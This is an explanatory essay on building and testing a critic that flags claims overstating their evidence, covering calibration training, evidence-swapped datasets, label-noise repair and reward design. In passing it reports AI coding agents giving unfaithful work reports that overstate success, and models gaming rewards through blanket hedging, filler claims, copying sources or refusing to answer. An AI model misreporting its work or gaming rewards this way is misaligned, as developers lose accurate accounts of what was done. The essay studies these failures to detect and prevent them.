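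Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They asked a model each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. They measured confidence in an answer as the share of the model's other answers to the same question that did not contradict it. They then added a hedge to each answer to match its confidence, and trained the model on the hedged answers. After training, the model's answer might be that Woody Allen was "very likely" the director of a film if most of its answers agreed.

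The method made the model's hedges match its consistency more closely. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship, the score for OLMo2 13B, an open language model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the main test. Accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions.

But consistency can come from a repeated mistake. If a model reads one small, flawed trial and writes "The drug reduces migraine days" ten times out of ten, the method assigns that claim a confidence of 1 and the hedge "certain". The measure would also miss many changes in strength, because answers that differ only in saying "may reduce" or "reduces" do not contradict each other and would probably count as agreement.

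Eikema and colleagues use another scale for hedges, based on research into how people interpret such words. On their scale, "likely" means confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, whereas the IPCC would call a probability of 0.6 "about as likely as not". Under GRADE, "likely" means moderate certainty and has no fixed probability.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, scored confidence against correct answers instead. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), trains a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Ordinary training of this kind rewards only correct answers, so a confident guess costs nothing. RLCR subtracts a *Brier score*, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. With *c* = 1 for a correct answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one,

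reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

A correct answer given with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer with confidence 0.1 loses only 0.01.

Under the Brier score, a model cannot increase its average reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence to avoid the penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². The model therefore always does better with a more probable answer. Log loss, the measure used above for soft labels, would not have this property. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would get 0.

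Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 percent. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with RLCR.

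The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the training came close to testing the use of evidence. A model trained this way should learn to be less confident when a paragraph is missing, since it will be wrong more often. But the reward still depends on whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess made without either paragraph gets the same reward as an answer found in the text, if the stated confidence is the same. The model may also know the answer from earlier training, and its high confidence would then be accurate even though the supplied passage does not support the answer. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method that also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, still scores confidence against correctness.

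RLCR also requires questions with known answers, which are usually unavailable for new research findings. In principle, a developer could replace "the answer is correct" with "the claim is warranted" and keep the same formula. The model would then learn to estimate the probability that a claim's evidence supports it. But someone would first have to compare each claim in the training set with its evidence and decide whether it is warranted.

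## How can a training set be built and cleaned so that the critic uses the evidence?

Comparing claims with evidence takes skilled labour, so developers have to choose which comparisons to pay for. The most useful examples show the same sentence twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that falls short, because a critic can't label both correctly by reading the sentence alone.

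### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

Whereas the synthetic recipe edits only the claim, *evidence swapping* keeps the claim word for word and changes the evidence so that the label changes. For example, "The drug reduces migraine days" could appear once with several large, consistent trials that warrant it, and once with trials that have some limitations and don't warrant it.

The method comes from fact-checking. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset built from edits to Wikipedia. Annotators looked at about 305,000 revised sentences and found 107,056 in which a fact had changed. For most of these, other annotators wrote two claims, one supported only by the old sentence and one only by the new. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million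 to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that sales were below 5 million, and the new sentence contradicts it.

A model trained on FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset, changed its verdict in only 56 percent of cases when the evidence changed. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86 percent and lowered its accuracy on FEVER by less than a percentage point.

Training on edited claims does not teach the same skill. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on claims whose numbers they had altered, such as an unemployment rate changed from 3.5 to 6 percent. They then tested it on pairs from VitaminC in which only a number in the evidence differs. The table shows how often the model judged both versions of the evidence correctly, and its accuracy on a separate test set of original and edited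 claims.

| Training examples | Both versions of the evidence judged correctly | Accuracy on original and edited claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – |
| Edited claims | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| Changed evidence | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on edited claims made the model much worse at following the evidence. In a typical mistake, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million. It had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which worked on the edited claims because the edits moved the number away from the evidence. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, since changing a number in a true claim normally makes it false. The experiment tested false numbers, not overstatement, but it is a good reason to train a critic on both kinds of change.

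### Making the second body of evidence

Wikipedia's edit history supplied both versions of the evidence for VitaminC. Research papers rarely come with such a history, so someone usually has to create the weaker version. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. Annotators first checked that a table or figure supported a sentence from the same paper. They then altered it so that it no longer did, for example by changing a number or swapping two labels in a graph's legend.

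The annotators could not make such an edit for 88 of 876 supported claims, because they found no change that was both logical and challenging for a model. Automatic editing can fail more often. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) describes a program that changes one fact in one passage so that the answer to a question changes. After automatic checks, 5,169 of its 7,276 attempts (71 percent) produced a usable edit.

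For overstatement, the edit should weaken the support without reversing the finding. In the migraine trials, an editor could cut six trials to two, widen the margin of error or add that many patients dropped out. Changing "fewer migraine days" to "more" would make both the hedged and the flat claim wrong, so the critic would only learn to spot contradictions. The editor also has to remove the authors' own conclusion or revise it to match the new evidence. Otherwise, the critic could just compare the claim with that conclusion. The new evidence also has to stay on the subject. When Qiu and colleagues trained fact-checking models with a placeholder instead of evidence, the models learned little except how to recognise the placeholder.

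The labelling instructions should define words of degree, for example by stating how many points count as a "large margin" in a given field. The SciClaimEval annotators set aside claims with such phrases because they could not tell whether a table supported them, but a critic of overstatement has to judge these claims.

Editing the evidence does not guarantee the right labels any more than editing the claim does. Let *s* be the strength of the claim, *w* the strongest wording that the original evidence supports, and *w′* the strongest that the edited evidence supports. Both labels are right only if

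*w′* < *s* ≤ *w*,

and weakening the evidence guarantees only that *w′* < *w*. Someone still has to check the claim against both versions. The advantage over the recipe is that each sentence appears under both labels, so even a mistaken edit does not teach the critic to flag flat wording.

However, if every claim is paired with one version of the evidence that supports it and one that does not, a system that sees both can use its verdict on one to infer the other. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* that this happened in a competition based on their dataset. The main ranking measured how often a system judged both versions of a claim's evidence correctly. The six best teams all exploited the pairing, typically by giving the two versions opposite labels, and the top two scored 98.1 percent. The best system that judged each version separately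 scored 73.8 percent.

In ordinary use, a critic sees one claim and one body of evidence, so developers should present each version separately. They should also include some evidence swaps that leave the label unchanged, such as replacing six good trials with eight.

### Four examples from one pair of sentences

The smallest useful design for the migraine pair has four examples:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
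|---|---|---|
| "The drug probably reduces migraine days" | Moderate | Warranted |
| "The drug reduces migraine days" | Moderate | Overstated |
| "The drug probably reduces migraine days" | Weak | Overstated |
| "The drug reduces migraine days" | Strong | Warranted |

A critic given only the wording gets two of the four examples right, whatever rule it follows, because each sentence appears once under each label. A critic given only the evidence can get three right by answering "overstated" for weak evidence and "warranted" for strong evidence, but it has to give both moderate examples the same label. A critic must use the claim and the evidence together to get all four right.

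The design leaves out two combinations, the hedged claim with strong evidence (warranted) and the flat claim with weak evidence (overstated). Adding them would raise the best possible score to 67 percent for a critic that reads only the wording and 83 percent for one that reads only the evidence. The training set should include some of these examples because the critic will encounter them in use, but they reward judging by the wording or the evidence alone.

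With two wordings, 75 percent is the lowest possible score for evidence alone if wording alone is to stay at 50 percent. Suppose each of the two hedged examples makes up a share *p* of the training set and each of the two flat ones a share *q*, so that *p* + *q* = ½. The best score from evidence alone is then

*p* + *q* + max(*p*, *q*) = ½ + max(*p*, *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q* = ¼.

Adding more wordings lowers the accuracy of judging by evidence alone. A developer could add "The drug may reduce migraine days" twice, once with weak evidence, which warrants it, and once with very weak evidence, which does not. Judging by wording alone is still right 50 percent of the time, but judging by evidence alone is now right in four of six cases, or 67 percent. In general, with *k* wordings, each paired once with evidence just strong enough to warrant it and once with evidence one level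 weaker, the accuracy from evidence alone is (*k* + 1)/(2*k*).

The descriptions of the evidence also have to vary. If strong evidence is always described as "several large, consistent trials", the critic can learn to recognize that phrase rather than weigh the trials. Some of the strong evidence should come from a single very large trial, and some of the weak evidence from many trials that share a serious flaw.

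### Testing for both shortcuts

To check a dataset for shortcuts, a developer can train one classifier on the claims alone, another on the evidence alone and another on both. All versions of a claim should go together into either the training set or the test set, so that no classifier can score well by memorising claims from the training set. With the four-example design, a claim-only score well above 50 percent means that some feature of the claims predicts the label. An evidence-only score well above 75 percent suggests that the edited evidence is recognisable as edited.

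In Wright and colleagues' claim-only test on biomedical claims, described earlier, handwritten negations revealed the label, but swapped medical terms hardly did. They point out that a language model might not score exactly at chance even on a dataset without such clues, because its training data probably covered some of the subjects.

Labels can be wrong even when the claim-only score is near chance, since random labels would give the same result. Annotators examined 100 of the claims that Wright and colleagues' program had altered and found 93 of them readable. If the original claim was true, only 15 of those 93 were definitely false, while 75 might also have been true and 3 definitely were. The training set nonetheless labelled altered claims of this kind "refutes".

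Some clues to a claim's label have little to do with its meaning. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) built a dataset by having a language model write true claims about US Supreme Court rulings and then plausible false versions. The false versions averaged 212 characters and often contained conditions beginning with "unless", so a classifier could have picked them out by their length or detail. They told the model to rewrite each false version as a short general principle, which cut the average to 108 characters and brought the style close to that of the true claims.

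That fix would not work for overstatement, because removing a condition from a claim strengthens it and can change its label. Tayebi Arasteh controlled for style by turning a trial's result into a true claim and a false one that differ only in the direction of the effect, but this produces reversed claims, not overstated ones. Evidence swapping avoids the problem because a short, flat sentence and a longer, hedged one each appear under both labels, so length doesn't predict the label.

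Evidence-only tests are less common, but models can learn to judge from the evidence alone. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found that models for checking political claims most often did best when they saw only the evidence, and so could not have been checking the claim. Adding the claim made a negligible difference or made them worse. The equivalent fault in a critic would be to flag every claim that comes with a small trial, even a hedged one such as "The drug may reduce migraine days".

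Overall accuracy can hide such faults. In a test on FEVER, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, found that the classifier that was genuinely sensitive to evidence used only the evidence text. This sensitivity lowered accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would not have chosen that classifier.

A capable model may also answer from memory. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 real-world claims with 81.0 percent accuracy from the claims alone and 87.3 percent with the correct evidence. With passages from a simple search program, its accuracy fell to 38.1 percent. Some of the 81 percent may come from unevenly distributed labels, so a claim-only score should be compared with the score from always giving the most common label. On CaseFacts, for example, GPT-4o got 60 percent of verdicts right without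 looking anything up, but always answering "supported" would have got 56 percent right. Swapping the evidence so that the label changes makes memory less useful, because what the model remembers about the claim stays the same.

### Repairing labels that are already wrong

A developer who already has a training set made with the synthetic recipe may want to repair it instead of starting again. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the mislabelled ones were 200 flat claims with strong evidence and 100 hedged claims with weak evidence.

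The simplest repair is to discard every pair with a doubtful label, but this removes the pairs the critic most needs to see with corrected labels. Such filtering is common in machine-written datasets. For CaseFacts, a model judge removed 1,484 of 10,471 claims because the case summaries did not support them. A perfect judge would discard 300 of the 1,000 pairs and leave 700 with no wrong labels. In all 700, the hedged claim is acceptable and the flat one is overstated, so the critic could reach 100 percent by looking for hedges and would never see an example in which that fails.

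A model judge can propose the corrections. The prompt that Liao and colleagues wrote is a useful template, even though people disagreed with the "overstated" labels it produced. It gives the judge an evidence sheet and a list of claims, and asks for one of five labels:

- Supported: the results establish the claim at its stated strength and scope.
- Overstated: the results support only a weaker or narrower version.
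- Contradicted: the results show that the claim is false.
- Interpretation: the claim explains a result or judges its importance, and the results do not settle the matter.
- Not covered: the sheet lacks the relevant facts.

The judge also has to quote the evidence for its choice. It can label a claim "interpretation" or "not covered", so it doesn't have to choose "supported" or "overstated" when neither fits.

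Relabelling with a judge works only if the judge's mistakes do not depend on a claim's wording. A judge that fails to detect missing hedges, as several cheap ones do, would pass unhedged claims whatever the evidence, and one that tends to reject confident language would reproduce the recipe's errors. Putta and colleagues used one family of models to write claims and another to check them, so that the judge would not favour its own family's text. Their judge agreed with people on 97.4 percent of 500 claims, but people had approved all 500, so the figure does not measure how many bad claims the judge lets through.

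Statistical methods look for wrong labels without any new judgements. *Confident learning*, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in a 2021 paper, has four steps:

1. Divide the data into parts and train a classifier several times, leaving out a different part each time. Each example then gets a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.
2. For each label, average the probability that the classifiers gave to that label across all the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
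3. Flag an example as probably wrong if the probability of the other label reaches that other label's threshold.
4. Remove or reweight the flagged examples and train again.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class, and that the classifier can learn the right pattern despite the errors. The recipe violates both assumptions. A classifier trained on the 1,000 pairs might give every flat claim a probability of 0.98 of being labelled "overstated" and every hedged claim the same probability of being labelled "acceptable". Both thresholds are then 0.98. The 200 mislabelled flat claims have a probability of only 0.02 for "acceptable", so the method flags none of them. It misses the 100 mislabelled hedged claims for the same reason.

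A cruder filter that removes every label the classifier disagrees with can delete correct labels. Suppose the data also includes 50 flat claims that authors wrote themselves from equally strong evidence, correctly labelled "acceptable". The 200 edited claims outnumber them, so the classifier will predict "overstated" for all 250, and the filter would delete those 50 correct labels.

*Soft bootstrapping*, which Reed and colleagues proposed in 2014, adjusts the labels during training. At each step, the critic scores a small batch of examples and then trains on a mixture of the given label *y* and its own score *q*:

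*t* = β*y* + (1 − β)*q*,

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.8, a label of 1 ("overstated") and a score of 0.2 give a target of 0.84. The method assumes that the critic's predictions are often better than the labels, which can be true when a few wrong labels are scattered among many similar examples with right ones. When the label is wrong for every flat claim with strong evidence, nothing keeps the score down. Even if the critic starts with a sensible score of 0.2 and then matches each new target exactly, its score goes to 0.84, then 0.97, and on towards 1.

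Bootstrapping makes more sense when the starting labels come from a judgement of each example. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, used it to train a detector of false statements. They compared their detector with an earlier one, MIND, whose training labels depend on how the text was made. A program cuts off Wikipedia articles, has a language model write the next sentence, and labels that sentence a hallucination if its names don't match those in the original. This rule mislabelled the true statement that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal as a hallucination.

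MIND scored about 70 percent on held-out examples labelled the same way as its training data, but only 52 percent on statements known to be true or false. Srey and colleagues had a model reason about each statement and used its confidence as the starting label. They then combined bootstrapping with a loss that discourages the detector from being too sure of labels that may be wrong. Their detector scored 90 percent, close to the 91 percent that the same design reached with correct labels. MIND and this detector also had different inputs and training material, so labels do not explain the whole gap between them, and the test does not show how much bootstrapping contributed. The test also measured whether statements were true, rather than whether the evidence warranted them.

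### Why average error rates can't correct the labels

*Loss correction* takes the errors as given and tries to allow for them. In the version known as forward correction, from a 2017 paper by Patrini and colleagues, the developer does the following:

1. Estimate ρ₋, the share of warranted claims labelled "overstated", and ρ₊, the share of overstated claims labelled "acceptable".
2. Convert the critic's score *q*, the probability that a claim really is overstated, into the probability *q′* that its label is "overstated":

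   *q′* = (1 − ρ₊)*q* + ρ₋(1 − *q*).

3. Train the critic by comparing *q′*, instead of *q*, with the label.
4. Use *q* as the score once training is over.

In the 1,000 pairs, 1,100 claims are warranted and 200 of them are labelled "overstated", so ρ₋ is about 0.18. Of the 900 overstated claims, 100 are labelled "acceptable", so ρ₊ is about 0.11. If these errors were random, the correction would work. Among many similar warranted claims, 18 percent would be labelled "overstated", so the best *q′* would be 0.18, which corresponds to *q* = 0, the correct value.

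But the errors are concentrated in two groups of claims. All 200 flat claims with strong evidence have the label "overstated", so the loss for each is −ln *q′*, which is lowest at *q* = 1, where *q′* is highest. The corrected critic therefore still assigns a probability of 1 that these warranted claims are overstated. For the 100 hedged claims with weak evidence, the same reasoning gives *q* = 0, which is also wrong.

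Estimating the rates separately for each group does not help. The recipe labels every flat claim "overstated", whether it is or not, so within that group ρ₋ = 1 and ρ₊ = 0. The formula becomes

*q′* = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

With the correction, the loss is zero whatever score the critic gives, so the labels no longer do harm, but the critic also learns nothing from them.

A better algorithm could not recover the missing information from the same data. One medical field might accept several large trials as enough for "The drug reduces migraine days", while a stricter field might not. Given the same originals and evidence, the recipe would produce identical training sets for both fields. Any method that uses only the training set would then produce the same critic for both, and that critic would be wrong in one of them. The developer therefore needs someone who applies the field's standard to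 provide new labels for flat claims with strong evidence and hedged claims with weak evidence.

### Where to spend the human checks

Fresh labels are affordable because the developer knows roughly where the errors are. Other machine-made datasets also have weak spots. When people checked the claims for CaseFacts, they accepted more than 90 percent of those labelled "supported" or "refuted", but only 44 of 59 that relied on a ruling the court had later overturned. A procedure for the recipe's data could have five steps:

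1. Sort the pairs by the strength of their evidence, using information that does not depend on the claim's wording. This could be the number and size of the trials, an existing GRADE rating or a model's answer to a neutral question about the evidence.
2. Have annotators check the flat claims in the strong group and the hedged claims in the weak group, without telling them which claims a model edited.
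3. Have them check both claims in a random sample of the remaining pairs, to find errors that the sorting missed.
4. Replace the wrong labels and set aside any claim for which the annotators cannot tell.
5. Rebalance the training set so that neither wording alone nor evidence alone predicts the label too well.

The sorting can be rough. Suppose it finds 80 percent of the 200 pairs with strong evidence and 80 percent of the 100 with weak evidence, but also puts 70 moderate pairs into each group. The annotators then have 230 flat claims and 150 hedged claims to check. If they make no mistakes in these 380 checks, they correct 240 of the 300 wrong labels, and the share of wrong labels falls from 15 to 3 percent. Checking 380 randomly chosen claims would correct about 57.

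The other 620 pairs still contain 60 wrong labels, and a random sample of 100 pairs would include about 10 of them. These may have something in common. For example, the sorting rule may have missed strong evidence from a single very large trial because it counted trials. The developer can then change the rule and have annotators check the additional pairs it selects.

The training set still needs rebalancing after the 240 corrections, because most pairs have moderate evidence and a hedge detector would match 88 percent of the labels. One solution is to give each of the four combinations in the migraine design a quarter of the total training weight. Each of the 80 corrected hedged claims would then count several times as much as a claim with moderate evidence. A mistake in one of them would do more harm, so a second annotator should check them.

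Evidence swapping can supply more of the rare combinations. An annotator who has just confirmed that a set of trials supports "probably reduces" already knows those trials, so judging the same sentence against a weakened version of them should take much less time than reading a new paper.

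## How should the finished critic be tested and used?

A test set with edit-based labels rewards the same mistakes as the training set, as the earlier comparison of two critics showed, so people need to label the test claims by comparing them with the evidence. Even with those labels, overall accuracy can mislead, because a perfect hedge detector still gets 85 percent of the claims in the 1,000 pairs right.

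### Four groups of claims

A better test splits the claims into four groups, flat or hedged and warranted or overstated, and reports accuracy for each. The table shows the results for the 1,000 pairs. It covers the hedge detector and two critics that use only the evidence. The strict critic flags a claim unless the evidence is strong, and the lenient critic flags it only if the evidence is weak.

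| Group | Claims | Hedge detector | Strict, evidence only | Lenient, evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and warranted | 200 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat and overstated | 800 | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Hedged and warranted | 900 | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| Hedged and overstated | 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All claims | 2,000 | 85% | 65% | 65% |

The hedge detector has the best overall accuracy of the three, but it gets every claim wrong in two of the four groups. Each evidence-only critic fails badly in one group. Only a critic that compares the claim with the evidence can do well in all four, so a developer who wants a single number should use the lowest group score.

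A random sample will contain few claims from the small groups, so the developer has to look for more of them. With 100 claims in a group, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. The test also works for other kinds of strengthening, such as causality, where "causes" replaces the flat wording and "is associated with" replaces the hedged wording.

Real text can supply claims for the small groups. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what AI coding agents tell developers about their work. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the services it would connect to, then reported that it "should start normally". The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it, so the claim was both hedged and overstated.

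Another report stated without hedging that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded. The command normally creates that file, so the annotators accepted the claim. The researchers' detector flagged it because no later step had confirmed that the file existed. A critic that requires direct confirmation of everything will often make this mistake, mainly on warranted claims stated without hedging.

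### How many flags are correct?

Even an accurate critic raises many false alarms when overstated claims are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are overstated, the rest are warranted, and the critic correctly labels 90 percent of each kind. It flags 90 overstated claims and 90 of the 900 warranted ones, so half of its 180 flags are wrong.

A balanced test set hides this problem. With 500 claims of each kind, the same critic would raise 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90 percent of its flags would be correct.

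The recipe's training data is balanced too, so the critic learns to score claims as if half of them were overstated. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a claim is overstated. If only one claim in ten is overstated where the critic is used, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/9 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5. This correction assumes that overstated and warranted claims each resemble their counterparts in the training data.

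The flags in the example are still useful to a human reviewer. Someone who reads the 180 flagged claims will find 90 overstatements, compared with about 18 in 180 claims chosen at random. But a program that weakened every flagged claim would also weaken 90 warranted ones. These errors could be concentrated among flat claims. If 180 of the warranted claims are flat and all 90 false alarms fall on them, the program would weaken half of the warranted flat claims.

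Yang and colleagues tested their detector, FaithDetector, on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. They called a claim "unfaithful" if it was false or went beyond what the agent's records established. Their published rates imply that about 484 claims were unfaithful, and that the detector flagged 421 of these and 42 of the other 1,872. About 91 percent of its flags were correct. If only 2 percent of the claims had been unfaithful, about 44 percent of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

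### Does training on synthetic claims help with real ones?

*SynClaimEval* also tested whether machine-written claims make good training data. GPT-4o summarised 600 long documents, including medical papers, government reports and meeting transcripts. For each one, it wrote claims that the document supported, then altered them to add unsupported details or contradict the source. The claims' labels passed a human check. The researchers trained two small models on about 4,000 of these claims, half of them supported.

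The models were tested on new synthetic claims, on 5,299 sentences from summaries, and on 700 claims about long financial reports. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right (1 is perfect). Ranges cover the different ways of generating the training claims.

| Model and extra training | Synthetic claims | Summary sentences | Financial claims |
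|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama, synthetic claims | 0.77–0.82 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Llama, human-written examples | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Llama, both | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, synthetic claims | 0.79–0.82 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.60–0.62 |

The gains from synthetic claims alone were small and uneven. Qwen, the stronger model to begin with, improved slightly on summary sentences and got worse on the other two tests. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially on the 700 financial claims.

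The synthetic test also predicted performance on the financial test poorly. Training Llama on about 17,000 short human-written examples lowered its score on synthetic claims but raised it on financial claims. A developer who relied on the synthetic test would therefore have rejected a useful training set. Combining human-written and synthetic examples gave the best score on financial claims. *SynClaimEval* covers unsupported and contradictory claims, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on claims whose hedges had been removed.

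FaithDetector avoids synthetic training claims. Yang and colleagues first sorted 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated its success, for example by calling a task complete when part of it was missing. The researchers used the resulting categories to guide GPT-6 Astra as it checked each claim against the agent's records. With this guidance, the model found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in the test, compared with 60 percent when they only asked it whether it could find any. One researcher labelled the test claims and another verified the labels, which is less independent than having each label the claims separately. The results also don't distinguish hedged from flat claims, so a four-group test on real reports remains to be done.

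### Judges that react to hedges

Many developers will build the critic from a general-purpose model, which may already react to hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test for this. A judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the candidates without changing the answers.

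GPT-4o judged 844 correct answers and accepted 92.7 percent of them in their original form, but only 73.7 percent with an expression of doubt. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 95.0 to 47.8 percent, while for GPT-4 Turbo it rose slightly. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, at 87.3 percent without the doubt and 87.0 percent with it.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train other models to get higher scores. All five scored unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it by 22.6 percent on average.

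*Style over Substance?* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a more confident and a less confident style. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the more confident ones. AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently favoured the confident versions. The AI reviewers in the study by Liao and colleagues seemed to have the opposite preference, so developers should measure the bias of the judge they plan to use.

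The critic's verdict should change when a hedge brings an overstated claim within its evidence, and stay the same when the claim was already warranted without the hedge. Adding "may" to a claim about a drug reduces the evidence it needs, whereas in EMBER the right answer stays right whether or not the writer expresses doubt. The four-group test checks whether the verdict responds this way, unlike a test that rewards ignoring hedges.

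The recipe teaches a bias opposite to the existing one against hedges, because it treats the hedged version as better in every pair. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred answer usually had more hedges. On a separate set of pairs, its preferences had a correlation of 0.26 with the difference in hedges, compared with 0.07 for the original model. The preferred answers in training were also longer and often had exclamation marks, so the hedges may not explain the whole shift. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a critic trained on the recipe's pairs would learn to favour hedges.

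The combined score would not depend on the evidence for each claim, even if the two biases cancelled out on average.

### When the critic's score becomes a reward

The critic's mistakes matter more if a developer uses its score to train a writing model, because the model will learn to exploit them. Suppose the model has 100 findings about drugs, of which 20 have strong evidence, 70 moderate and 10 weak, and it loses a point each time the critic flags a claim. The table compares four ways of writing, using GRADE's wording as the standard.

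| How the writer words its claims | Points lost to a hedge detector | Points lost to a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| "Reduces" every time | 100 | 80 |
| "Probably reduces" every time | 0 | 10 |
| "May reduce" every time | 0 | 0 |
| Wording that matches the evidence | 20 | 0 |

With the hedge detector, the writer loses points for describing the 20 strong findings correctly. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to hedge everything, regardless of the evidence. The perfect critic doesn't penalise claims that match the evidence, but a writer that uses "may" everywhere still gets full marks, because the critic flags only overstatement. The reward therefore also needs to favour informative wording. A small bonus for stating strong findings flatly is enough with the perfect critic, but with the hedge detector the bonus has to outweigh the penalty for a flag. Unless that larger bonus depended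 on the evidence, it would also encourage flat claims when the evidence is weak.

No published experiment appears to have used a critic trained on edit-based labels as a reward, so this prediction is an inference. The closest direct evidence comes from image captioning in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), where a judge model compared each caption with a reference caption, checked the differences against the image and counted errors. The judge already had instructions to count a hedge as an error when the image was clear. Without a separate penalty for hedging, phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" still made up 1.75 percent of the words after training, compared with 0.89 percent with the penalty, so the writer hedged more but was far from hedging everything.

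Other experiments suggest that a stronger penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering hard questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models trained on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. On one hard puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right in 40.6 percent of attempts and wrong in 48.4 percent. The model trained with a penalty five times the reward for a right answer declined to answer every time. Hedging is a different behaviour, but it also avoids the penalty by giving less useful information.

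Writers can also evade a penalty without hedging. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, judges that gave each caption one overall score led to shorter captions with fewer invented details but more missing facts. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models rewarded for staying faithful to their sources learned to copy them, and that common defences only moved the problem elsewhere. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), about two fifths of the long answers contained filler claims, and one reward rose with the number of such claims. A writer rewarded for the share of its claims that the critic passes could similarly offset its overstatements by adding trivial true claims.

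### Penalising understatement

Penalising the writer for each hedge can discourage blanket hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* does roughly this, but allows some hedges without penalty, depending on the caption's length. Invented details fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, while missing facts rose only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80. But a caption writer can usually see what is in the image. A medical writer often has weak evidence and should say so, and counting hedges would penalise that writer for being accurate.

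Another method is to require a minimum amount of information. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) describes a reward with one part for avoiding errors and another for including at least as many pieces of information as the original model did. This discourages a writer from leaving findings out, but it would not discourage hedging, because "The drug may reduce migraine days" and "The drug reduces migraine days" each count as one piece of information.

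A penalty for understatement therefore has to depend on the evidence. Let each level of overstatement cost α and each level of understatement cost β. Suppose the writer is choosing between "probably reduces" and "reduces", and the evidence supports the flat claim with probability *p* and otherwise only the hedged one. The hedged claim has an expected cost of β*p*, and the flat claim has an expected cost of α(1 − *p*). The flat claim is the better choice when

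*p* > α / (α + β).

With no penalty for understatement, the threshold is 1, so the writer never gains from a flat claim. If overstatement is penalised four times as heavily as understatement, the threshold is 0.8. If the penalties are equal, it is 0.5, and the writer should make a flat claim even when it is only slightly more likely than not to be warranted. Penalising understatement therefore makes the writer more informative but leads to more overstatements in borderline cases.

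The penalties for different errors in *ClaimDiff-RL* show a similar trade-off:

| Penalty for serious errors | Invented details per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for minor errors | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| Moderately higher | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| Much higher | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The extra penalty also needs extra labels, because the critic has to identify the strongest wording that the evidence supports. An error there can now push the writer to overstate. It is safer to penalise only claims that are clearly too weak and leave the writer some freedom near the boundary between two levels.

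### Checking reports against the work itself

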